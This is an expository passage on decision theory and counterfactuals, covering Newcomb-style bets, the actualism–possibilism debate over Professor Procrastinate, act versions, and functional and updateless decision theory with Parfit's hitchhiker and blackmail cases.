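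However, the rescaled credences can differ from one act to another, as they do in evidential decision theory. If every state settles what the agent does, conditioning on the states that permit an act is the same as conditioning on the act, and the two theories agree. Sandgren and Williamson reply that they set outcomes aside because it is futile to pursue them, not because the act is evidence against them. This explains their motive but does not change the theory's advice. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that the predictor deduced her choice from the past and the laws. She could then take both boxes and find the opaque box full only by violating a law. With that outcome set aside, she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she should take one box. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the selective theory supports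 two-boxing in every version of the problem, as Sandgren and Williamson intended it to.

It is also unclear how sure the agent must be that an outcome would violate a law. If she must be certain, the slightest doubt makes Simone's bet worth nearly $9,900 again. Setting a threshold below certainty avoids this, but any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge but do not choose among the three options. Since people are rarely certain of the laws, the choice would affect almost any real case.

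In a later paper, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Williamson and Sandgren blame the standard method for assessing counterfactuals rather than the decision theory. One repair they develop, which Schwarz had also proposed, uses impossible worlds in which the agent does B although the past and the laws rule it out. She can then keep both H and L when she evaluates B. But supporters of this repair have to say what else is true in such a world, and logic alone cannot settle this because the world is already inconsistent.

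### Letting the decision determine what to hold fixed

McNamara's solution is a version of causal decision theory in which the context determines which facts the agent holds fixed. He represents the context as a question whose possible answers partition the possible worlds. When the agent considers an act, she holds the actual answer fixed. Each answer must be causally independent of her acts and compatible with every one of them.

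In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true. The agent therefore holds L's truth value fixed, and the value of betting on L equals her credence in L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box. She holds that amount fixed, so she takes both boxes.

Ahmed's bet on the past is harder, because there are two suitable questions. One is whether H is true, and it favours bet 2. The other also asks whether L is true:

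| | L true | L false, H true | L false, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | $1 | $1 | −$10 |
| **Bet 2** | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |

The payoffs are the same as before, but this division favours bet 1 because the agent is almost certain of L. She cannot hold the answers to both questions fixed, because some combinations of answers rule out one of her acts. On McNamara's theory, she therefore holds neither fixed and spreads her credence over all the ways of ranking worlds by closeness. With no restriction on the rankings, her credence that an outcome would result from an act equals her credence in the outcome given the act. The theory then agrees with evidential decision theory and recommends bet 1.

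McNamara gets the verdicts he wants without giving up standard logic. But his approach brings back the original worry about added facts, since two agents with the same beliefs and desires could get different advice if different questions were salient to them. His rules exclude some questions, but in the bet on the past they allow two that support opposite choices. A similar pair seems to exist in Newcomb's problem if the predictor deduces the agent's choice from the laws. The first question is whether the box is full, and the second is both whether it is full and whether the laws hold. If McNamara merged these questions too, he would recommend one-boxing. To avoid this, he needs a reason why the second kind of question is salient in the bet but not in Newcomb's problem.

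### Ahmed's case for evidential decision theory

Ahmed rejects causal decision theory and defends evidential decision theory instead. An evidential reasoner asks only what to expect given each act, so she does not have to decide whether the past or the laws would have been different. If she is certain of F, she is also certain of F given any act to which she gives some credence, so certainty is enough to make a fact safe for her to add. She takes bet A in the bet on the laws, the bet on the initial state and the combined bet, and she takes bet 1 in Ahmed's bet on the past.

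A causal theorist cannot match all these verdicts while treating everything outside the agent's control as fixed. Suppose the agent is certain of the laws L and has a credence of 0.5 in a past H, where H and L together entail that she does A rather than B. If supposing B changed neither credence, she would still have a credence of 0.5 that H and L are both true, which is impossible if she does B. So supposing B must lower her credence in L or in H. Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that this kind of conflict affects a wide range of theories, none of which can recommend both betting on the laws and two-boxing in a version of Newcomb's problem that depends on the same laws.

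This is a good argument that causal decision theorists have to give something up, but not that they should give up their whole theory. They could hold the laws fixed and accept one-boxing in the rare case where a predictor deduces the choice from those laws, while still taking both boxes when the predictor is merely reliable. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing in both cases. It can also recommend avoiding a harmless food because eating it is a sign of illness. Those who find this advice worse than one-boxing in the rare case have reason to repair causal decision theory instead of abandoning it.

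## How fully an option should be described

Most of the facts we have added to antecedents so far, such as the weather or the contents of a box, were outside the agent's control. But an added fact can also be a further act, either something the agent would do later or something other people would do. Whether that act belongs in the description of her option depends partly on whether she can decide it now.

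### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from the philosopher Holly Smith, who first published as Holly Goldman. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would not write it. We can give the possible outcomes these values:

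| What Procrastinate does | What the student gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | A first-rate job offer | 10 |
| Declines | Mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer | 5 |
| Accepts and does not write | No offer | 0 |

If he is certain of all this, the formula for U(A) gives accepting a value of 0, so accepting loses to declining. But accepting and writing has a value of 10, so it beats declining. The reversal has the form of a Sobel sequence, which we can continue for another step:

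- If Procrastinate accepted, the student would get no offer.
- If he accepted and wrote the review, the student would get a first-rate offer.
- If he accepted and wrote the review but forgot to send it, the student would get no offer.

Uncertainty makes the reversal smaller but does not remove it. If p is his credence that he would write the review if he accepted, accepting is worth 10p, and it beats declining only if p is more than 0.5. Adding "and writes" to the option's description raises the value of accepting by 10(1 − p), the most our earlier bound allows.

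Suppose that someone ought to do whatever is better than the alternative. Then Procrastinate ought to accept and write, since 10 is more than 5, but he ought not to accept, since 0 is less than 5. Most people find it obvious that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, you ought to do the other too. This principle fails here because Procrastinate does not write the review in the closest world where he accepts, so accepting is worth 0 even though accepting and writing is worth 10.

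### Castañeda's problem

Philosophers came to such cases through Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself. He assumed that an agent ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative. He also assumed that if she ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B.

If the best thing a teacher called Tom can do on a warm day is to open the window and shut the door, the second assumption implies that he ought to open the window and that he ought to shut the door. The first assumption then implies that each of these actions is better than every alternative, including the other, which is impossible.

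Lars Bergström replied that opening the window and shutting the door are not alternatives, because Tom can do both. That seems right for this case, but it does not remove the conflict between the two assumptions. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal suggested assigning each act to a time and comparing it only with other acts available then. Harold Zellner showed that this was not enough. In his example, Tom's best course is to commute to campus and teach his classes, his second best is to stay behind and lend his car to a couple for a date, and his worst is to commute and skip his classes. If he would skip his classes after commuting, commuting is not the best thing he can do at the time, even though it is part of his best course. The case has the same structure as Procrastinate's, and no rule about which acts are compatible or simultaneous settles whether Tom should set out for campus.

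### Actualism: what would happen

Goldman and Sobel independently proposed actualism in 1976, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended another version in 1986. Actualists hold that an act's value depends on what would happen if the agent performed it, including what she would do later, so on their view Procrastinate should decline.

The best argument for this is that someone else bears the consequences. If Procrastinate accepts, the student will get no offer, and it doesn't help the student that Procrastinate could have written the review. A friend who knew Procrastinate well would surely advise him to decline.

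Under actualism, we can add to "accept" only what would be true if he accepted, which is also the condition for cautious monotonicity. We can therefore add "and does not write", which leaves the value of accepting at 0, but not "and writes". Jackson and Pargetter hold that the conditionals relevant to what someone ought to do are those whose antecedents fully describe the circumstances, because adding information can change a conditional's truth value.

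This restriction still allows "accept and write" to count as an option in its own right. If it does, simple actualism implies that Procrastinate ought to accept and write and also that he ought to decline, and he cannot do both. Goldman avoided this by having the agent first compare the acts immediately open to her by what would follow each, then consider what to do after the best one. Sobel ranked whole lives, but only those that would follow from some act available at the moment. On both versions, Procrastinate ought to decline and has no obligation to accept and write.

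Jackson and Pargetter instead kept both obligations. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument that Procrastinate can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, the claim that he would not write if he accepted would be false, so he would have had no obligation to decline. Stalnaker's selection function gives the same result. If Procrastinate in fact accepts and writes, the closest world where he accepts is the actual one, and accepting is worth 10.

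On Jackson and Pargetter's view, what someone ought to do depends on a set of options, which leads to strange verdicts if the set is too coarse. Suppose a man can go to work (value 10), gamble at home (5) or kill someone at home (−100), and that if he did not gamble, he would kill. If the options are gambling and not gambling, the view implies that he ought to gamble. Jackson and Pargetter can point out that he ought to go to work if we list all three options, but then he needs to know which list to use.

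The most common objection to actualism is that it can recommend terrible acts to people who could easily avoid them. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) gives the example of Tammy, who has caught a stray cat. If she let it go, she would later catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortured it for five minutes now, she would never torture it again. Actualists must conclude that she ought to torture it for five minutes, although she could let it go and leave it alone. An actualist can correctly answer that letting it go would be worse for the cat, but this justifies the torture by appealing to Tammy's own cruelty.

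### Possibilism: what the agent could do

Possibilists hold that someone ought to do an act if it is part of the best series of acts she could perform over the rest of her life. Prawitz and Westphal defended this idea before it had a name, and Feldman (1975) developed another early version in *World Utilitarianism*. On this view, Procrastinate should accept because he could accept and write, and Tammy should let the cat go.

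Possibilism has two advantages. It does not excuse people from obligations because of their bad character, and it preserves the inference from "he ought to accept and write" to "he ought to accept". To see why the inference holds, let the possibilist value of an act be the value of the best course open to the agent that includes it. Accepting is then worth 10, the larger of 10 and 0. Every course that includes accepting and writing also includes accepting, so accepting and writing can never be worth more than accepting. If accepting and writing is better than declining, then accepting is too. Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, similarly notes that if possibilism is true, an act that is right when compared with one set of alternatives is right when compared with any other set that contains it.

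Possibilists therefore let an agent include her own later acts in an option, provided she could perform them. But the sailor cannot evaluate sailing by how it would go in calm weather, because the weather is not up to her. Possibilists also hold fixed what other people would do, so if a lazy assistant were supposed to write the review for Procrastinate, he could not ignore the assistant's laziness.

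The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can produce the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts because accepting is part of the best course, the student ends up with nothing. Christopher Woodard makes the same point about self-interest with the example of Smith, who is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board. Telling her to buy it seems like a way of wasting her money.

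Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and a conditional obligation to decline *given that* he would not write. His friend advises him to decline, but Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child's turning right, and he always does the opposite of what we tell him, we should not tell him to turn right.

These replies are consistent, but they give Procrastinate two "oughts" for a single decision. In *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, Timmerman accepts both, treating one as moral and the other as practical. Suppose Sally could buy a concert ticket today, and the profits would save two lives. If she kept her money, she could save three lives tomorrow, but she would instead buy a ticket then and save nobody. Timmerman holds that she is morally obliged to keep the money and save the three,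 so we can blame her if she does not, but that she has most practical reason to buy the ticket today. Decision theory is concerned with the practical question, on which he sides with the actualists.

### Securitism: what is under present control

Procrastinate's case leaves out something important, which is whether he could make himself write the review by resolving to do so now. Consider two versions:

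- **The resolution would work.** If he accepted, it would be because he had decided to harm the student with a false promise. But if he decided now to accept and write, he would do both.
- **The resolution would fail.** Whatever he decides now, he would put the review off when the time came.

Goldman revised her theory in 1978 to account for this difference, and Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross later developed similar views. According to securitists, an agent should choose the best course that she can secure now, roughly by forming an intention that would lead her to carry it out. She then ought to do any smaller act that belongs to that course.

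| | The resolution would work | The resolution would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Actualism, comparing "accept" with "decline"** | Decline | Decline |
| **Possibilism** | Accept | Accept |
| **Securitism** | Accept | Decline |

Securitism gives the most sensible advice in both versions. If Procrastinate can ensure that he writes by deciding now to do so, it would be absurd for him to decline because he is about to decide not to write. If he cannot, he has to treat his later laziness as he would treat someone else's.

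Goldman's own argument for the change involves two acts performed at the same time. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Her options, from best to worst, are to stay in her lane without accelerating, to change lanes and accelerate, to change lanes without accelerating, and to accelerate in her lane and hit the truck. She is about to change lanes without accelerating. She should accelerate, given that she will change lanes, and she should stay in her lane, given that she will not accelerate. If she did both, she would hit the truck.

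Each piece of advice adds to the act a true fact about what Jones is freely doing now. She might even be certain of both facts, but she can change them. Goldman concluded that an agent should not hold such facts fixed. Jones should compare complete descriptions of what she could do now, and the best option is to stay in her lane without accelerating.

Securitists allow an agent to add to her act whatever she can secure now, and the rest depends on what would in fact happen. Their critics think this still excuses people too easily. Timmerman and Swenson imagine Gabi, who has $500. If she kept it until tomorrow, she could save three lives with it, but she would buy a tablet instead, and nothing she can decide today would prevent this. So she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. Securitism permits this, but Timmerman and Swenson think she seems just as blameworthy as if she had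 waited. They also offer actualists some replies and argue that possibilists face a comparable problem about blame.

The objection is stronger against securitism as a theory of moral obligation than as a theory of choice. If Gabi cannot affect what she will do tomorrow, keeping the money will not save anyone, though we can still criticise her for being someone who would not save them. Securitists have more difficulty defining present control. Goldman's test was whether the agent would carry out the course of action if she now wanted to, but some philosophers object that people do not directly control what they want. Portmore requires that the agent be able to have the necessary intentions and attitudes, and that these attitudes be permissible. On this view, if Doug could avoid eating pizza tonight only by irrationally believing that his life depended on it, he has no obligation to avoid it.

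### Different versions of the same act

An agent can often perform an act in several ways, even if nothing happens later. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can walk while talking, walk silently or not walk. Walking while talking would have the best outcome, and walking silently would have the worst. If she walked, she would do so silently. She therefore ought not to walk if the only alternatives are walking and not walking, but not walking is wrong if all three alternatives are listed. Gustafsson calls this the problem of act versions.

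The usual solution, maximalism, is to compare only maximally specific acts, those to which the agent could add no further voluntary act. Walking is less specific, but she ought to walk because walking is part of the best maximally specific act. Gustafsson instead argues that we should compare each voluntary act only with not doing it, a solution he traces to Jeremy Bentham. On this view, she ought not to walk, but she ought to walk and talk.

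His view gives conflicting obligations, as Jackson and Pargetter's does, but he offers a short proof that an agent can normally avoid violating them. Suppose she performs the best combination of acts open to her, and one of these acts, x, is wrong. Then the outcome would have been better if she had not done x. But no combination has a better outcome than the one she performed, so none of her acts is wrong.

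Ross gives a counterexample to this kind of view. A grandfather is about to give a little girl a glass of arsenic by mistake, which would kill her. He could instead give her water, or he could give her drain cleaner, which would injure her badly but not kill her. If he did not give her drain cleaner, he would give her arsenic. So it seems he ought to give her drain cleaner. Gustafsson replies that the grandfather also ought to give her water, and that giving her water is the only way to avoid all wrongdoing. Gustafsson adds that actualists who are maximalists reach similar verdicts when the acts come one after another, as in Procrastinate.

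This reply protects the grandfather only if he considers all of Gustafsson's verdicts together. If he asks only whether to give the girl drain cleaner, the answer is yes, and acting on it would be disastrous. To find the course of action that violates no obligation, he has to compare complete courses of action, as maximalists already recommend.

Gustafsson's positive argument is about the meaning of "ought". It seems true by definition that one ought to do x if and only if it is wrong not to do x. Not walking can be on the maximalist's list, but walking as such cannot, because it has more specific versions. Maximalists therefore need one explanation of why some acts are wrong and another for the rest. This is a real problem for a moral theory that aims to explain every use of "wrong", but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what to do.

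In *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions* (2014), Gustafsson argued that maximalism gives the wrong prescriptions in some cases and proposed evaluating combinations of acts instead. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* (2019), he argued that, on standard assumptions about free will and counterfactuals, there are choices where no available act would comply with objective act consequentialism if the agent performed it. Which counterfactuals are true can depend on which act she performs, so that whichever act she chose, another would have been better. The proof about the best combination assumes that this does not happen. Gustafsson thinks that such cases are equally troublesome for maximalism and for his own view.

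### Other people's acts

The lawn example raises the same question about other people's acts. Utilitarian generalization, as Gruzalski (1981) uses the term in *Utilitarian Generalization, Competing Descriptions, and the Behavior of Others*, is the view that whether an act is right depends on what would happen if everyone did acts of that kind. Walking on the lawn is wrong on this view, but permissible if judged only by the consequences of the single act.

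The result depends on how we classify the act. David Lyons argued in a 1965 book that a description of an act should include other people's relevant behaviour. On this view, the lone walker is walking on the lawn while hardly anyone else does. Only a few people could do that at once, so the grass would survive. Lyons argued that the two tests always agree if we describe acts completely.

Some philosophers tried to limit what such descriptions could include. Gertrude Ezorsky allowed only properties that everyone in the group could share without contradiction. Her rule seems to exclude "while hardly anyone else does", because people cannot all walk on the lawn while hardly anyone else does. Gruzalski objects that the rule still allows irrelevant details. In a voting case, for example, it allows "being an act of missing lunch", because every voter could miss lunch.

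Gruzalski cites Sobel's 1970 response to Lyons in *Inquiry* for cases where several acts together more than meet a threshold, and so produce an effect that is not a consequence of any one of them. Such cases conflict with some of Lyons's remarks. Suppose that the grass dies if at least 50 people walk on it, and that 80 people do. If any one of them had stayed away, the grass would still have died, so no single walk makes a difference. Adding "while 79 others do" to the description does not change this. But the 80 walks together kill the grass, and if nobody had performed an act of that kind, it would have lived. So the two tests seem to disagree even about fully described acts.

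Someone deciding whether to cross the lawn can take this into account without the generalization test. Her walk kills the grass only if exactly 49 other people walk on it. If her credence in this is 0.01, the grass is worth 1,000, and the shortcut is worth 5, then the expected loss from crossing is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the gain is 5, so she should go round. She cannot choose how many other people walk, so their behaviour affects the probabilities of her outcomes, not the description of her options. If the walkers could make a binding decision together, "we all walk" would be an option for the group, but still not for her.

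### What the logic leaves open

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter separate how to evaluate options from how to select them. A logic of conditionals helps with evaluation. Together with the agent's credences and values, it yields a value of 0 for accepting and 10 for both accepting and writing, and both figures are correct. It does not determine which of them Procrastinate should compare with the value of 5 for declining.

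Procrastinate can describe his options too briefly or too fully. If a firm resolution would get him to write the review, then by considering only "accept" he overlooks a course worth 10 that he could secure now. If the resolution would fail, "accept and write" includes something he cannot now bring about. A decision theorist can avoid both mistakes by including in an option everything the agent can settle by deciding now and leaving everything else to the weights. For example, if a firm resolution would give Procrastinate a 70% chance of writing the review, his option is "accept with a firm resolution", which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and he should take it. If the chance were only 30%, the option would be worth 3, and he should decline.

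Another conditional, "if Procrastinate resolved now to accept and write, he would do so," can express this kind of control, but the logic gives it no special status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that possibilists and actualists can agree that the conditional is false, that he would not write if he accepted, and that he could still do both. They would still disagree about whether accepting and writing is a relevant option for him. To settle that, a theory of options has to specify which kind of ability matters for choice and when the agent must have it.

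## Functional decision theory and impossible antecedents

Procrastinate's option should include everything he can settle by deciding now. Functional decision theorists take an unusually broad view of what an agent can settle, because they include the output of her decision function wherever anything computes or predicts it.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

A decision function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and selects an act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give this rule:

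FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(F = a)]

P stands for the agent's credences, G for a graph of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. F is a variable in her own model of the world that represents the output of FDT(P, G, x). For each act a, she sets F to a, as in an intervention on a causal model, and calculates the expected value of the outcome. "Argmaxₐ" picks out the act with the highest expected value. The procedure refers to its own output, but this is harmless because she can have a variable for the output without yet knowing what the output is.

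The corresponding rule for causal decision theory is:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

In causal decision theory, the agent sets her physical act, and only the effects of the act change. In functional decision theory (FDT), she sets the output of her decision function, and everything that depends on that output changes while the rest stays as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, although neither affects the other, because both depend on the same sum. But if the calculators are both pink, the colour of one does not depend on the colour of the other.

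The difference matters when an agent plays against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. In separate rooms, each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist holds the twin's choice fixed and defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more either way. A functional decision theorist supposes first that the function she and her twin share outputs "cooperate", and then that it outputs "defect". She would get $1,000,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, so she cooperates.

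For the same reason, she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. This agrees with Horgan's backtracking argument, but FDT does not share his difficulty with medical cases. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless, an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke. The lesion does not compute or predict her decision, so it stays fixed when she supposes a different output.

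She can therefore safely add a fact to both antecedents if it would hold whichever output the function gave. She can add that the lesion is present, but not that the opaque box is full. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument for two-boxing, and they point out that every way of constructing hypothetical situations has its own notion of dominance.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. Nothing will force her to pay once she is there, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. If she reaches the city, should she pay?

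Let a free ride be worth $0, and assume that the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would not. If the hitchhiker's function outputs "pay" for someone who has reached the city, she has a 99% chance of a ride. If it outputs "refuse", she has a 1% chance. The expected values are:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

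Paying is far better. But if she adds "and I am already in the city" to both antecedents, the order reverses:

| What she supposes | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Her function gives this output | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| Her function gives this output and she is in the city | −$1,000 | $0 |

Adding this fact raises the value of refusing by $990,000, the most our earlier bound allows, because it removes the 99% chance that a refuser dies in the desert. This reversal occurs even if the driver is barely better than chance at predicting, since without the added fact, paying is better as long as her accuracy is above about 50.03%.

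Yudkowsky and Soares report that causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay, because each conditions on being in the city, where paying only loses $1,000. The functional decision theorist also knows that she is in the city, but she uses that observation to choose which variable to set. She asks what would follow if her function gave this or that output *for the input "city"*, and she lets the rescue depend on that output. She neither adds the observation to her antecedent nor conditions on it before calculating the values.

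A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows what this involves. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose she sees that both are full. She considers different outputs for the input "full" but keeps her beliefs about the output for "empty". Let q be her credence that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, the values are:

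One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000

If q is 1, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000, although she can see the $1,000,000 in the other box. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a policy that assigns an act to every possible observation. They say this makes a difference in some problems with several agents, but not in the problems they discuss.

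### Antecedents that could not be true

Suppose the hitchhiker's function outputs "pay" for the input "city". If the function is deterministic, this is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, so "My function outputs 'refuse' for this input" is impossible. Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are called counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory relies on them.

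On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, every counterpossible is true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this result. (He is not the Williamson who writes with Sandgren.) His main argument runs as follows:

1. The truth of A □→ C depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, no possible world makes A true, so none makes both A and C true, whatever C is.
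3. All counterfactuals with impossible antecedents therefore have the same truth value.
4. "If A were true, A would be true" is always true. So all the others are true as well.

This conflicts with many people's judgments. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems false that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Williamson thinks such judgments come from a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here. He also thinks counterpossibles can be informative. If someone you trust says, "If Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5," you can learn that Plato could not have been Socrates.

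A chooser needs a different kind of information. If all counterpossibles are true, then it is true that the hitchhiker would die if her function output "refuse", but also that she would get a free ride and that she would pay for a ride. If she used her credences in these three conditionals as weights, they would add up to more than 1 even if she were only 50% confident that her function outputs "pay". The same thing happened with the sailor's vacuously true conditionals.

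On this view, antecedent strengthening is also trivially valid for counterpossibles, because adding a condition to an impossible antecedent leaves it impossible. But the hitchhiker needs "if my function output 'refuse', I would probably die" to be true and "if my function output 'refuse' and the driver misjudged me, I would probably die" to be false. A functional decision theorist therefore needs counterpossibles that can be false and are non-monotonic.

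One way to get them is to add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In the closest world where the function outputs "refuse", most of mathematics could be as it actually is, and the driver could still be a good judge of character. Williamson acknowledges that this would block his argument, since the truth of a counterfactual could then depend on what happens in impossible worlds. But the approach needs an account of which impossible worlds are closest. The same problem arose when Williamson and Sandgren used such worlds to keep both the past and the laws fixed.

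Yudkowsky and Soares instead put mathematical facts into a graph and intervene on them. In the hitchhiker's graph, arrows run from the function's output to what she would do in the city and to the driver's judgment. She replaces the function's actual output with "refuse" and follows the arrows. No contradiction arises, because the graph does not include the calculation that makes "pay" the correct output. Gallow's causal models avoid contradiction similarly, because none of them contains the agent's choice, the initial state and the laws together.

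This works if the agent already has the right graph. But no general rule determines which mathematical facts she should keep. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Would 6289 + 1048 then be 7338, or still 7337? Would a calculator that adds by a different method also show 7337? The facts of ordinary arithmetic depend on one another, so any answer breaks some connections and keeps others. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

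They also consider avoiding impossible antecedents by asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, but object that the predictor would still be predicting her actual function. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to suppose that the predictor reasons as if her actual function behaved like the other one, which reintroduces the impossible supposition.

This reply is convincing for a twin but less so for the hitchhiker. The driver reacts to the hitchhiker's character, so if she had been the kind of person who refuses, the driver would probably have left her behind. That is an ordinary causal counterfactual with a possible antecedent. But if one twin had been the kind of person who defects, nothing would have made the other different, so the agent needs a further reason to suppose that both would have changed.

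### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections, some of which concern the theory's advice, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing similar will happen to you again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so you can't choose not to be.

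Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case. A program will publish an agent's secret, costing her $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that for 0.09% of refusers, the blackmailer wrongly predicts that they will pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. FDT recommends refusing even after the blackmail letter has arrived, when the secret will certainly be published if the agent refuses.

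In nearly all the situations that make refusing look good, no letter arrives and nobody refuses anything. Schwarz points out that the antecedent therefore cannot be "I refuse", since by the Identity principle it is trivially true that if the agent refused, she would refuse. He recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted and discuss only what would happen if FDT gave a certain output. Their formula is already stated in terms of FDT's output, so the objection affects how they describe the theory more than the theory itself.

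The dispute over the advice is harder to settle. Functional decision theorists say their agents do better because they get more rides out of the desert and fewer blackmail letters. Schwarz replies that this depends on what we compare. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. He accepts that an engineer might want to build an agent that blackmailers leave alone, but the engineer could build a vengeful causal decision theorist who would rather be ruined than give in. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

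The best reply for FDT is that causal decision theorists themselves would pay to bind themselves to refuse, given the chance before the blackmailer made her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory should not advise people to stop following it. However, a causal decision theorist can answer, as in the case of training oneself to take one box, that the usefulness of a commitment is no reason for someone who never made it to act as if they had.

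Schwarz also argues that FDT agents can do worse over their whole lives. Suppose that having children would make me miserable, but that my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, I would probably not exist. I would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT tells me to have children. A causal decision theorist in my position would have no children and be happier.

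A functional decision theorist could reply that the happier person benefits from her father having followed FDT. If her whole family had reasoned as she does, she would probably not have been born. This seems a fair answer to the claim that her theory is more successful, but it does not make FDT's advice attractive, since I already exist and my decision cannot put that at risk.

Schwarz's other objections concern the impossible supposition:

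- **Mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions.** To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that whatever follows mathematically from the supposition would be true. If the hitchhiker reasoned this way, every outcome would follow from "refuse".
- **The resulting credences are incoherent.** While supposing that her function outputs "refuse", the hitchhiker presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the function outputs "pay". So she is certain of some claims while rejecting what they imply, which the laws of probability forbid.
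- **Nothing says which other outputs stay the same.** If FDT gave a different answer to this problem, would it also give different answers to other problems? If so, it could recommend an act here because of the advantages of a different act elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate some of this. They note that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, were false, even though it may well be impossible for it to be false. But this shows only that people can reason about claims whose truth they do not know, whereas the hitchhiker may know what her function outputs.

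Their graph gives a better reply. If the model contains only the function's output and what depends on it, nothing in the model contradicts "refuse", and her probabilities over its variables are coherent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such models to notes on scratch paper, which can leave out a great deal. They also use separate variables for different inputs, so a new output for "full" need not change the output for "empty". But whoever draws the graph has already decided what to leave out and which outputs can vary separately, so the reply shows that the theory can give coherent advice, not that this advice follows from the theory alone.

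### Agents that choose by proof

Another approach replaces the graph with a search for mathematical proofs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, wanted a precise definition of the best decision available to an artificial agent. They treat the agent as a program A(), which outputs a policy, and its environment as a program E(), which outputs how well things go. They then use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. Their procedure is a version of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009:

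1. Start with the best possible outcome.
2. For each policy π, check whether PA proves "if A() = π, then E() = this outcome".
3. Select the first policy for which there is such a proof. If there is none, move to the next best outcome and repeat.

Suppose a blackmailer has read the agent's code and will release a computer virus only if he expects the agent to pay. The agent loses nothing if he doesn't release the virus, $100 million if it pays, and $150 million if it refuses after the virus is out. PA proves that if the agent's policy is to refuse, it loses nothing, because the blackmailer would foresee the refusal. PA does not prove the same for a policy of paying, so the procedure selects "refuse". The procedure doesn't need a graph, because the proof itself must establish how the blackmailer's prediction depends on the agent's code. No real computer could carry out the procedure, because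 it would have to determine whether a proof of any length exists.

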